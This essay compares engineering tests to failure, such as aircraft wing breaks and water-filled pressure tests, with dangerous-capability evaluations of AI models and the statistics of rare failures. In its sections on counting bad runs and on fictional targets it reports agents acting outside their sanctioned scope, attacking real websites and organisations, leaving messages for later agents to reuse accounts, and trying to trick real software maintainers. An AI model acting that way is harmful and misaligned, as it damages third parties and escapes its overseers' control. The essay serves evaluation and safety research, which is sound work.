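This is a rough measure. The multiple-choice test records the letter the model assigns the highest probability, even if the model would have refused to answer, so most of the gap probably reflects greater compliance. A model that complied with every request and picked at random among the four options would score 25% for dangerous capability without any relevant knowledge. The result is good evidence that refusals hide ability, but weaker evidence of how much harm the stripped models could do.

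OpenAI used far more effort before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises. The resulting models still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "high" level in both areas. gpt-oss might slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology.

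These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. The test was severe for 2025, when few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But the company can't recall the weights, and anyone who has them can apply better methods later.

Adding computation requires much less skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. With 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The tenfold increase in budget therefore improved performance substantially, though by less than the year and a half of model development did.

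Repeated attempts can matter as much. If a model has a 2% chance of completing a task in each run and the runs are independent, evaluators who run it ten times have an 18% chance of seeing a success, while an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance. The evaluators would need about 150 runs to have a 95% chance. Real runs share causes of failure, so the true figures will differ. The value of another attempt also varies by field. A hacker may be able to try again within minutes and see at once whether it worked, while a failed attempt in a biology laboratory can waste weeks.

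### Safety margins in AI frameworks and the EU Code

AI companies use margins mostly to cover the time between tests. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models again after every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines training computation with improvements in algorithms, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It planned to set its early-warning tests to trigger before a model reached a dangerous level, leaving a "safety buffer" for growth in capability before the next round. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods.

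The sixfold and fourfold figures limit how much a model may improve before somebody tests it again. They resemble factors of safety but don't specify how hard the testers should push. To specify that, companies mostly describe the attacker they want to match, as OpenAI does.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is more explicit about what a margin should cover. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The Code gives no number for the margin, but it must suit the risk and allow for the possibility that capabilities will improve after the assessment, that elicitation was too weak or that attackers might bypass safeguards. Signatories should also elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could.

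A numerical margin would be hard to use without a clear threshold. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Yet all twelve companies they reviewed scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, so an outsider can't tell whether a company has stopped well short of "severe" or just past it.

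### What a factor of 1.5 would multiply

A bridge engineer multiplies an estimated weight in tonnes and can check the estimate by weighing trucks. Elicitation effort has no such unit. Evaluators can count tokens and attempts, but nobody can say how many tokens equal a better prompt or a week of harmful fine-tuning. Even for tokens, a factor of 1.5 would be small. If performance rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in budget, using 1.5 times as many tokens brings only about 18% of the gain from using ten times as many.

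The F-111 test also combined two kinds of severity, load and cold. This was possible because engineers could convert both into the length of crack that would break the part. An evaluator would need a similar conversion between tools, training and computation that holds from one model to the next. The available evidence suggests that no conversion would hold, since some models keep improving with extra computation long after others have levelled off.

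The load also grows after the test, because each useful technique that somebody publishes raises it for every model already released.

Evaluators could choose a margin without a theory behind it, as aircraft engineers did with their safety factor of 1.5. The engineers relied on a record of which aircraft flew safely, and they kept adding to it. Evaluators could build a similar record by comparing each released model's best score from before release with the best score anybody gets from it on the same tasks six and twelve months later. After a dozen or so models, they would know roughly how much their tests tend to underestimate a model's abilities, and could set their warning level that far below the dangerous one.

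Such a margin would apply to the score, which is measurable, and would not need a common unit of effort. It would still miss techniques that attackers keep secret, and a new kind of model could fail to follow the pattern. The EU Code allows this approach, because it lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the factors a margin should take into account.

Evaluators could adapt the bridge manual's adjustments as requirements rather than percentages, since nobody can justify a figure like 10% more elicitation for a model whose weights will be published. They could agree in advance that open weights require a test with harmful fine-tuning, and that a model meant to stay on the market for years needs retesting as techniques improve. They might accept less testing for a model that only a few vetted customers can use under close monitoring.

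Zipay and colleagues' warning about misusing the factor also applies to capability evaluations. If a tool crashes whenever the model calls it, or a grader marks correct answers wrong, a bigger token budget may raise the score a little and hide the fault. Evaluators need to find and fix such errors separately, and reserve the margin for attackers who get more out of the model than the evaluators did.

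## Breaking specimens: samples, scale and the whole structure

In a test to failure, engineers break a copy of the structure they mean to use. For the Boeing 777, they used the second aircraft off the assembly line, according to Boeing's *777 Full Scale Static Testing, January 1995*. Passengers fly on other aircraft built to the same drawings, so the result applies to those aircraft only as far as the tested one is a fair sample.

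### From coupons to a complete aircraft

Aircraft are expensive, so manufacturers do most of their destructive testing on smaller specimens. Boeing's *Bending the 777-9* (2026) describes a "building block" approach. Engineers first stress thousands of coupons (small samples of material) in extreme conditions. They then move on to parts and assemblies, and test a whole aircraft only at the end.

Larger specimens can show things that smaller ones can't. Coupons are cheap enough to break in quantity, so they show how much a material's strength varies from piece to piece. A joint adds bolt holes and uneven load transfer between parts. A component adds its own shape and can buckle as a whole. For the 787, Boeing broke a wing box, the beam that carries most of a wing's load. FlightGlobal reported that the box was about 15 metres long, half the length of a wing, and held until the load passed 150%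 of the limit load.

Boeing's head of 787 development told Paul Hoversten of *Air & Space* magazine that certification rests on analysis, supported by tests. Engineers use results from small specimens to predict how a larger one will behave, then load the larger one and compare the result with the prediction.

Engineers have to test for wear separately. The fourth 777-9 that Boeing built went straight from the factory into a rig that will put it through 120,000 simulated flights, more than three lifetimes, at about 160 a day. Most are short flights in good weather, and a few simulate thunderstorms over mountains. By July 2026 the aircraft had completed more than 63,000.

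### Three full-scale tests near the target

On 14 January 1995, Boeing bent the wings of its 777 test aircraft upward by about 25 feet (7.6 metres) over two and a half hours, until they snapped. Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995* gives the load as 154% of the maximum expected in service. The requirement was 150%, so the wings needed no strengthening. Aviation Week reported that they broke as forecast, which gave Boeing good evidence that its calculations were right.

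The Airbus A380's wing broke at 145% of the limit load in a 2006 test, according to FlightGlobal's *Airbus to reinforce part of A380 wing after March static test rupture*. That was 3.3% short of the target. The wing broke between the inner and outer engine mounts after bending more than 24 feet, AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* reported. Airbus decided to fit reinforcing strips to the stringers, the long stiffeners inside the wing. On wings already built, the strips and their bolts added 30 kg, according to a Flight International report copied into the forum thread *A380 modification because of the test results*. Airbus planned to machine the extra strength into later parts, its head of A380 wing engineering told Max Kingsley-Jones of the same magazine. The co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company insisted that the test would not be repeated, Flight International reported.

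Even a full-scale strength test misses some weaknesses, because loading a wing once to a very high level is a poor way to find cracks that develop over years of flying. In 2012 European regulators ordered inspections of every A380 for cracks in the wing-rib feet, which attach the wing's internal ribs to its skin. Airbus put the cost of the modifications at €260 million, according to AIN's *EASA Requires A380 Structural Inspection for Cracking* (2013).

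The 777X broke even closer to its target. In September 2019, its fuselage tore open at 148% of the limit load, which is 99% of the required load. Dominic Gates of the *Seattle Times* reconstructed the break from photographs and an anonymous source. Boeing had bent the wings up by more than 28 feet and both ends of the fuselage down, which squeezed the underside just behind the wing until its aluminium skin buckled and ruptured. Boeing had also pressurised the cabin beyond normal levels, which this kind of test doesn't usually require. The escaping air blew out a passenger door, and the first news reports wrongly blamed a cargo door.

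No test of a wing on its own could have exposed this weakness, because the compression came from loading the wings and fuselage together. That is the best argument for breaking a whole aircraft after so many smaller tests. An engineer at the American aviation regulator told Gates that Boeing probably wouldn't have to repeat the test. Boeing had measured the structure up to 99% of the target, so it could compare those measurements with its computer models, reinforce the weak area and prove the last 1% by analysis.

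### How many specimens to break

As a statistical sample, one aircraft is nearly worthless. Suppose each specimen has the same chance R of surviving a test load, independently of the others. All n specimens then survive with probability Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, engineers need enough specimens that a product with reliability R would get through by luck only 1 − C of the time. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C gives

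n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To be 95% confident of 95% reliability, engineers must test 59 specimens, and all of them must survive. For 99% reliability at the same confidence, 299 must survive without a failure. If engineers allow one specimen to break, they need 93 specimens instead of 59 to show 95% reliability. A single unbroken specimen gives 95% confidence only that the reliability is above 5%.

Manufacturers can test only one aircraft because they aren't relying on this formula. They know from coupons how much the material varies, and they can calculate how the aircraft should bend at each load. With one specimen, they can check that prediction at hundreds of points before the specimen breaks. Evaluators of AI models can't calculate an agent's behaviour in this way, so they have to count outcomes over many trials.

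### Counting the runs that go wrong

AISI's *Incident Report* covers a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which an agent took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, meaning that it acted outside the scope its testers intended. If every run had the same independent chance of this, about 8%, an evaluator who did ten runs would see no unsanctioned action a little over 42% of the time. The evaluator would need 36 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

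Rarer events take far more runs to observe. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity runs and found six in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. That is about 1 run in 23,500, and at that rate evaluators would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. When Anthropic began testing cyber capabilities in February 2025, it used 40 challenges. At the same rate, running each challenge once would have had a 0.17% chance of showing such an event.

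Everybody in the next bay heard the 777X break, but a person or a program has to search the records to find a bad run. Anthropic's count in July was six. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and in August found another incident, which dated from January. The published rates therefore include only what has been found, and the true rates may be higher.

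The formula also assumes that the runs are alike, and these weren't. AISI tested seven models, and its counts imply that Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted outside the scope in 9 of 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. At those rates, a set of ten runs would include no out-of-scope action about 10% of the time for Mythos 5 and 75% for Sol. The average of 8% across all the runs is well below Mythos 5's rate and well above Sol's. The runs also used two different simulated networks, and in some of them a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules.

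The runs were also not independent, whereas cracking one coupon in a test laboratory doesn't affect the next. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

Anthropic's six runs were also clustered, with four of them attempts at the same challenge, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. To see how much clustering matters, suppose that 1 challenge in 100 has a hidden flaw that makes half of its runs go wrong, so that 1 run in 200 goes wrong overall. An evaluator who tries 600 different challenges once each has a 95% chance of seeing a bad run. If the evaluator instead runs six challenges 100 times each, the chance is only about 6%, and more repeats would hardly raise it, because the six probably don't include a flawed challenge.

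### Large parts and many attempts

Engineers have long known that large brittle parts tend to break at lower stresses than small ones. A chain breaks at its weakest link, and a longer chain is more likely to contain a very weak one. The Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull turned this into a formula for the probability P that a part of volume V breaks under a stress σ:

P = 1 − exp[−(V/V₀)(σ/σ₀)ᵐ]

Here V₀ is the volume of a test specimen, σ₀ is a stress that measures the material's strength at that volume, and m measures consistency, with a high m meaning that specimens break at nearly the same stress. The formula treats a large part as V/V₀ specimens joined together, so the part survives only if every specimen does. If a specimen has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking at some stress, a part with a thousand times its volume has a 63% chance of breaking at the same stress.

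The chance that a model does something at least once in n independent attempts has almost the same form:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − exp(−np) when p is small

The number of attempts n corresponds to the relative volume V/V₀, and the chance p on each attempt to (σ/σ₀)ᵐ. In both cases, a small test can show no failures because it contains too few opportunities for one. A behaviour that appears once in a million replies will probably not appear in a test of 10,000 replies, but a service that handles a billion requests would produce it about a thousand times.

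The analogy weakens when one attempt resembles the next. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes attempts at fresh questions from repeated attempts at one question. Fresh questions follow the formula above. With repeats of one question, the chance of at least one success rises much more slowly, because some questions almost never work however often somebody asks them. Suppose the chance of success averages 1% but varies widely between questions (as a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9). A hundred fresh attempts would then succeed at least once 63% of the time, while a hundred repeats of one question would do so only about 22% of the time. A thousand repeats would reach only 37%.

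Weibull's formula also lets engineers test a small specimen at high stress instead of a large one at low stress. If m is 10, doubling the stress on a small specimen makes it as likely to break as a part a thousand times larger at the original stress. Evaluators can similarly make a model's bad behaviour more likely and then correct for the increase.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small models 313 harmful questions without any tricks to get past refusals. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most predictable answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled randomly 10,000 times per question. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

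Sampling that often takes a lot of compute, so they made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity. They collected harmful answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. An answer that the unsafe version produces a thousand times more often than the original counts for a thousandth. The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. An engineer who breaks small specimens at high stress has to trust m, whereas here the computer calculates the correction for each answer. The method requires access to the model's weights. It also produces harmful outputs on purpose, and Schwarzer and Niekum, whose work appears below, warn that this may be dangerous when the failures are severe.

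### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Evaluators can also extrapolate from near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, even if it never actually did. They then used extreme-value statistics, the mathematics of record floods and other rare maxima, to predict the most dangerous question in a much larger set. They converted each probability p into a score,

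ψ = −log(−log p)

and found that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above ψ falls roughly along a straight line. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

Suppose the worst question in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. With ten times as many questions, the exponent has halved, from one in 10^6 to one in 10^3. If the line stays straight, the exponent halves again with each tenfold increase, so the worst question in 10,000 should have about a 3% chance, and the worst in 100,000 about 18%. A test of 1,000 questions can therefore point to serious trouble at 100,000, even if it produces no harmful answers.

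Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence as a substitute for harmful answers in general, because it is easier to compute. When they used 900 questions to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

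These forecasts assume that the questions in the test and in real use come from the same source. Later work casts doubt on that assumption. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful question 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. Some rewordings raised the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The researchers could still predict the worst case among unseen questions well, but this was an easy test. They divided the rewordings at random, so most unseen questions were closely related to ones they had measured, and the unseen set was only a little over twice as large as the measured set.

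*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method of Jones and colleagues to a harder test, using real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, in one of the worse cases by a factor of about 60.

Part of the explanation is that the highest scores don't always follow a straight line. More troubling, a small test set may lack a whole kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model had to guard a password and 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts contains none of these attacks about 87% of the time, while a set of 891 contains at least one about 94% of the time. No method of extrapolation can predict the effect of an attack from prompts that don't resemble it. An engineer would have the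 same problem if all the coupons came from sound plate and the aircraft had a bad weld.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst behaviour follows the forecast line. This cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password example and, with much gentler training, by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. Similarly, an engineering designer may prefer a consistent material to a stronger one whose strength varies. But a model may learn to lower the measured score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for such leaks in their example and found none.

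Extreme-value forecasts are useful for large numbers of similar requests to a chatbot, but evaluators should treat them as optimistic when attackers can invent new kinds of request. They are mostly untested for agents. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and the work of Angell and colleagues deal with single replies, and the only agents Schwarzer and Niekum tested moved around a simple grid. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) adds that estimating such a probability requires an explicit and reproducible distribution over text. Nobody has such a distribution for everything an agent might encounter during a day on a network.

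### From questions to simulated networks

AI evaluations have a rough equivalent of the sequence from coupon to aircraft. In cybersecurity, the smallest specimen is a written question. Evaluators can easily ask thousands of these, but the answers show only what a model knows. A model may describe an attack correctly, then get stuck carrying it out when a command returns an unexpected error.

A task with tools tests whether the model can act on its knowledge. Capture-the-flag challenges are tasks of this kind, and so are the benchmarks Anthropic has since added, in which models must find previously unknown flaws in software. These tasks still leave out much of a real attack. The agent is told that there is a flag to find, and usually which machine to look at. It rarely has to choose a target or use what it learned on one computer to get into another.

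The next step up is a cyber range, a simulated network such as the one used for AISI's 32-step attack. Like the 777X test, it can reveal effects that appear only when the parts work together, such as a password from one machine opening another. But a range contains only what its builders put in it. In AISI's test, an agent tried to trick real software maintainers into accepting malicious code. A simulated network without people could not have measured how well the agent did that.

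Unlike engineers, evaluators mostly can't connect the levels of testing by calculation. An agent with an independent 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps would complete the whole attack 19% of the time. Real agents go back and try another route, which makes this estimate too low, or spend hours on an early mistake, which makes it too high. Evaluators could at least use the smaller tasks to predict the score on the network before they run the full test, then check how well the prediction held. Boeing got that kind of evidence when the 777's wings broke as it had predicted.

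Gaps between the levels also cause trouble. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model a set of tests ranked by the severity of the danger each can detect. The result of interest is the highest level any test detects, which is a lower bound on the true level. Suppose a model has reached level Y and the evaluators want to know whether it has passed a threshold T. They miss the crossing with probability

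exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from T to Y

where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. If the sensitivity is 2 throughout and the model is one unit past the threshold, the chance of missing it is about 14%. If there are no tests in that range, r is zero and they are certain to miss it until the model reaches a level they do test. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current level and tests of much more severe dangers. Their model puts all danger on a single scale, which is a generous assumption given how uneven models are, but the warning about gaps doesn't depend on it much.

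### Identical copies and altered articles

Evaluators have one large advantage over engineers, which is that copies of a model's weights are identical, while aircraft from the same production line differ in their material and in the accuracy of their drilled holes. Evaluators can therefore test exactly what the company will release, and the test does not wear it out. They can also start a thousand copies at once, and another run requires mostly computation.

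Identical copies of a model also share every weakness, so a prompt that defeats one copy will tend to defeat all of them. Every flaw in a model is therefore a design flaw, closer to the cracks that sent the whole A380 fleet for inspection than to a badly drilled hole that endangers one aircraft.

The advantage also disappears when the setup changes. AISI notes that the model configurations it tested are not commercially available. A company may test one configuration and release another, and its customers then add their own tools. Further training changes the weights. Even an innocent rewording can make a harmful answer many times more likely, so a result for one configuration is weak evidence about the next.

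Airbus also changed its design after the test, adding strips to the A380's wing. It could calculate what the strips would do, and its parent company saw no need to break another wing. Evaluators can't calculate the effect of a new tool or another week of training, but they can repeat the test.

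## Making the failure harmless: water, distance and stand-ins

Before a test that might break a specimen, engineers have to decide where the released energy will go. With a pressure vessel, they first reduce the stored energy by filling the vessel with water instead of gas, then keep people at a distance because some energy remains.

### Why engineers test with water

Compressed gas behaves like a spring. If the vessel splits, the gas pushes outward until its pressure falls to that of the surrounding air, and the work it does on the way drives the blast. Paulsen (2009), in *Pressure Systems Stored-Energy Threshold Risk Analysis*, gives a widely used formula for that work:

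energy in gas = PV / (γ − 1) × [1 − (Pa / P)^((γ − 1)/γ)]

P is the test pressure, V is the vessel's volume and Pa is atmospheric pressure. γ describes how a gas cools as it expands, and is 1.4 for air. The formula assumes that the gas expands too quickly to take in heat from its surroundings.

Water hardly compresses at all. Under pressure P it shrinks by a fraction P/K, where K is its bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of about 2,200 megapascals (MPa). When the vessel splits, the water expands by only that fraction. Its pressure falls steadily from P to almost nothing, so on average it pushes with half of P:

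energy in water = ½P × V × P/K = P²V / 2K

A one-cubic-metre vessel at 10 MPa, about a hundred times atmospheric pressure, stores about 18 megajoules (MJ) of energy if it contains air and 0.023 MJ if it contains water, a ratio of about 800. If released, the air would expand to roughly 27 times its volume, and the water would expand by less than half a percent. Going by the comparisons in NIST's *NCNR Pressure Vessel Stored Energy Limit Calculation*, the air holds as much energy as nearly 14 ordinary gas cylinders, and the water about as much as one large firecracker. Some reference works use a simpler formula for gas, which gives about 25 MJ here and slightly strengthens the case for water.

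The advantage depends on getting the air out. A pocket of compressed air filling 1% of the vessel would hold 0.18 MJ, eight times as much energy as all the water. SLAC, a physics laboratory in California, requires mechanics to vent as much air as practical before raising the pressure (*Pressure Test Procedures*, 2021).

SLAC allows a gas test only if the system can't be filled with water or can't tolerate traces of it, and a manager has to approve the choice. Producers of industrial gases and liquefied natural gas routinely test with gas because their equipment has to stay dry, according to *New Criteria for Safety Distances during Pneumatic Pressure Testing* (2018).

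The codes of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) also set different test pressures for the two media. SLAC lists them as multiples of a vessel's maximum working pressure or a pipe system's design pressure:

| Equipment | Test with water | Test with gas |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure vessels, Division 1 rules | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Pressure vessels, Division 2 rules | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| Process piping | 1.5 (minimum) | 1.1 to 1.33 |

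Under the Division 1 rules, a vessel rated at 10 MPa has to hold water at 13 MPa but gas at only 11 MPa. Engineers who have to test with gas, the more dangerous medium, therefore get weaker evidence of the vessel's strength.

They also keep some protection in place. If the vessel's own relief valve would open below the test pressure, mechanics at SLAC remove or clamp it, but where practical they fit a temporary relief device with a higher rating. A gas test always requires a relief valve.

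### Distances and blast walls

Engineers work out how far away people should stand by converting the stored energy into an equivalent mass of TNT. ASME (2008) divides the energy by about 4.27 MJ per kilogram, so the air in the example is equivalent to 4.3 kg of TNT. The safe distance grows with the cube root of that mass, because a blast weakens as it spreads, so eight times the energy requires only twice the distance. By the same rule, replacing the air with water cuts the safe distance to about a ninth.

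Technical Safety BC's *Pneumatic testing procedures*, guidance from a Canadian safety regulator, allows contractors to use a standard minimum distance of 30 metres, based on the ASME method. They may come closer if they put the equipment in an engineered enclosure or build a barrier strong enough to withstand a sudden release of the stored energy, which also determines the distance needed without such protection.

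These calculations are less exact than they look. Paulsen cites two standard handbooks that differ by a factor of two on the blast pressure that would burst the eardrums of about 1% of people. NIST's distances account only for eardrum injuries, but a piece of steel can fly much further than the distance at which the blast is harmful.

Stored energy also affects who must approve the work. At NIST's neutron research centre, pressure equipment storing less than 1,356 joules needs no formal approval, while anything above 16,270 joules goes to a hazard review committee. Even the water-filled vessel in the example, at about 23,000 joules, would go to the committee.

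### Apollo 1: a rehearsal without fuel

On 27 January 1967, NASA rehearsed a countdown with three astronauts sealed inside an Apollo spacecraft on top of an unfuelled Saturn rocket. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch sites, the rehearsal "did not rate a hazardous classification" because the spacecraft had already run for longer in a test chamber. *NASA's First Disaster Happened on the Launch Pad* explains that NASA reserved that label for tests with things such as fuelled vehicles, high-pressure tanks or live explosives.

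The cabin contained plenty of flammable material and was filled with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure. It held over five times as much oxygen as the same volume of ordinary air. A fire broke out, probably from an electrical arc, and killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. The rising pressure held the inner hatch shut. Even without a fire, escape took at least 90 seconds, and the crew had never done it that quickly in practice.

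The NASA review board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* called the test conditions "extremely hazardous" and found that the organisations responsible had failed to recognise this. No fire, rescue or medical team was standing by. Firefighters took eight or nine minutes to arrive and doctors about twelve, according to NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary*, an extract from a 1968 Senate report. NASA officials had believed they had removed every source of ignition. The senators blamed overconfidence after years of successful work with pure oxygen.

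Apollo Explorer points out that the space centre already had many of the precautions the board recommended, but only in its plans for "hazardous" operations. The planners had wrongly classified this test as non-hazardous, so none of those precautions were used. They had checked the test against a list of hazards and were reassured by the absence of fuel. They should have asked what in the cabin could burn, and how the crew would get out if it did.

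Engineers later set fire to a full-scale mock-up with nobody inside, and the fire matched the real one almost to the second. The same test would have revealed the danger if they had run it before the rehearsal. The board recommended more such tests.

### The Orion crane: a hook that broke early

On 2 May 2020, the crane manufacturer Liebherr was testing a crane aboard the *Orion*, a ship for building offshore wind farms, in the German port of Rostock. The crane was designed to lift 5,000 tonnes, and the test was meant to load it to 5,500 by hoisting a barge. The hook broke at about 2,600 tonnes, according to OE Digital's *Liebherr*, which is about half the load the crane was designed to lift. The crane collapsed, two people went to hospital, and paramedics treated ten more on site. The ship entered service almost two years late, according to offshoreWIND.biz's *Orion Arrives at DEME Offshore's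 Base* (2022).

Project Cargo Journal's *Hook designer Ropeblock "appalled" by Orion accident* gives the barge's weight as 5,500 tonnes. The water was presumably still supporting more than half of that when the hook broke, so the load could hardly fall. The danger came from the ship, which rolled the other way when the load's pull vanished. The *Orion* did not capsize, but its crane was destroyed. Videos suggest that the momentum folded the crane over backwards, according to The Motorship's *Offshore wind vessels*. The naval architect Maarten Veldhuizen told the magazine that such a ship must be able to survive a sudden loss of load without capsizing.

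The preliminary investigation blamed the hook, which came from an outside supplier, but did not explain why it had broken. Project Cargo Journal's *DEME brings change to offshore wind farm installation as Orion joins fleet* reported that the owner had two beams added to stop the crane from falling backwards if it ever lost a load again, whatever the cause. A specimen may fail well below the target load, so the precautions have to be ready when loading begins. Testers also need to work out what happens after the first part breaks, including to the equipment that holds the specimen.

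### Fictional companies and planted secrets

Evaluators of AI models also make failure less harmful by replacing dangerous targets or materials with harmless stand-ins. In capture-the-flag exercises, a fictional company with simulated machines and planted secrets replaces a real victim, so nobody loses real data. If the task calls for malicious software, testers can ask for inert code, such as a program that leaves a harmless text file on a machine instead of wiping its disk. In biology, they can use a microbe that doesn't cause disease but requires much of the same laboratory work as one that does.

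Irregular tests models for AI companies, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. The model had to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract data from a database and try to avoid detection. Its instructions included the fictional company's name and the addresses of the simulated machines.

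Irregular normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but this time it missed a little-known site, which some models then attacked. Even if a name is unused when checked, someone could register it later. Internet standards reserve a few address endings, such as ".test", so that nobody can register a public site under them. Using one would have prevented this accident, though a model might recognise the address as fictional.

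A fictional target can also mislead testers, as the empty rocket misled NASA. If the agent has an internet connection, the test is hazardous no matter who the supposed victim is.

### A harmless virus and 153 novices

The best published example of a biological stand-in is the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI helps beginners with the practical work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a modified adeno-associated virus, a type researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells, in place of a dangerous one. The modified virus carried the gene for a glowing protein, which showed how many cells had taken in the DNA. The researchers measured how many copies of the virus's genome each sample contained to judge whether a participant had produced enough of it.

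The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They all had four hours of training in using language models before Hong and colleagues randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content turned off.

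Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

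The main measure was success in all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded, a difference that chance could easily explain. For cell growth alone, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

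The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that they were missing out.

The main result is weaker evidence that AI doesn't help than it first appears, because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely, and who learned only that the result was not significant, should still give the doubling about a 40% chance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about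 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

The trial also left out difficulties that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Participants did the tasks separately and never had to carry their own product through the whole process. Hong and colleagues caution that their result does not estimate the worst case, and the models they tested are more than a year old.

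### What changes along with the danger

Water is such a good stand-in because it removes most of the energy and leaves the measurement almost untouched. In a thin-walled cylinder of radius r and wall thickness t, the stress around the wall is

stress = Pr / t

The type of fluid doesn't appear in the formula. At 10 MPa, a cylinder with a radius of half a metre and a wall 25 mm thick has a stress of 200 MPa, whether it contains air or water. The weight of the water adds a little pressure at the bottom, about 0.1 MPa in a vessel 10 metres tall, which engineers can also calculate.

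Evaluators have no formula showing what stays the same when they use a harmless stand-in. Working with the harmless virus in Hong and colleagues' trial required manual skills that a written test can't measure. But the virus is used in many laboratories and well documented online, which may have helped the group without AI and narrowed the gap between the groups. A model might help more with a more obscure virus, or it might lack the information to help. Evaluators could investigate this by repeating the trial with two or three harmless microbes that differ in how much has been published about them. If the benefit from AI stayed about the same, they would have better grounds for applying the result to a dangerous microbe.

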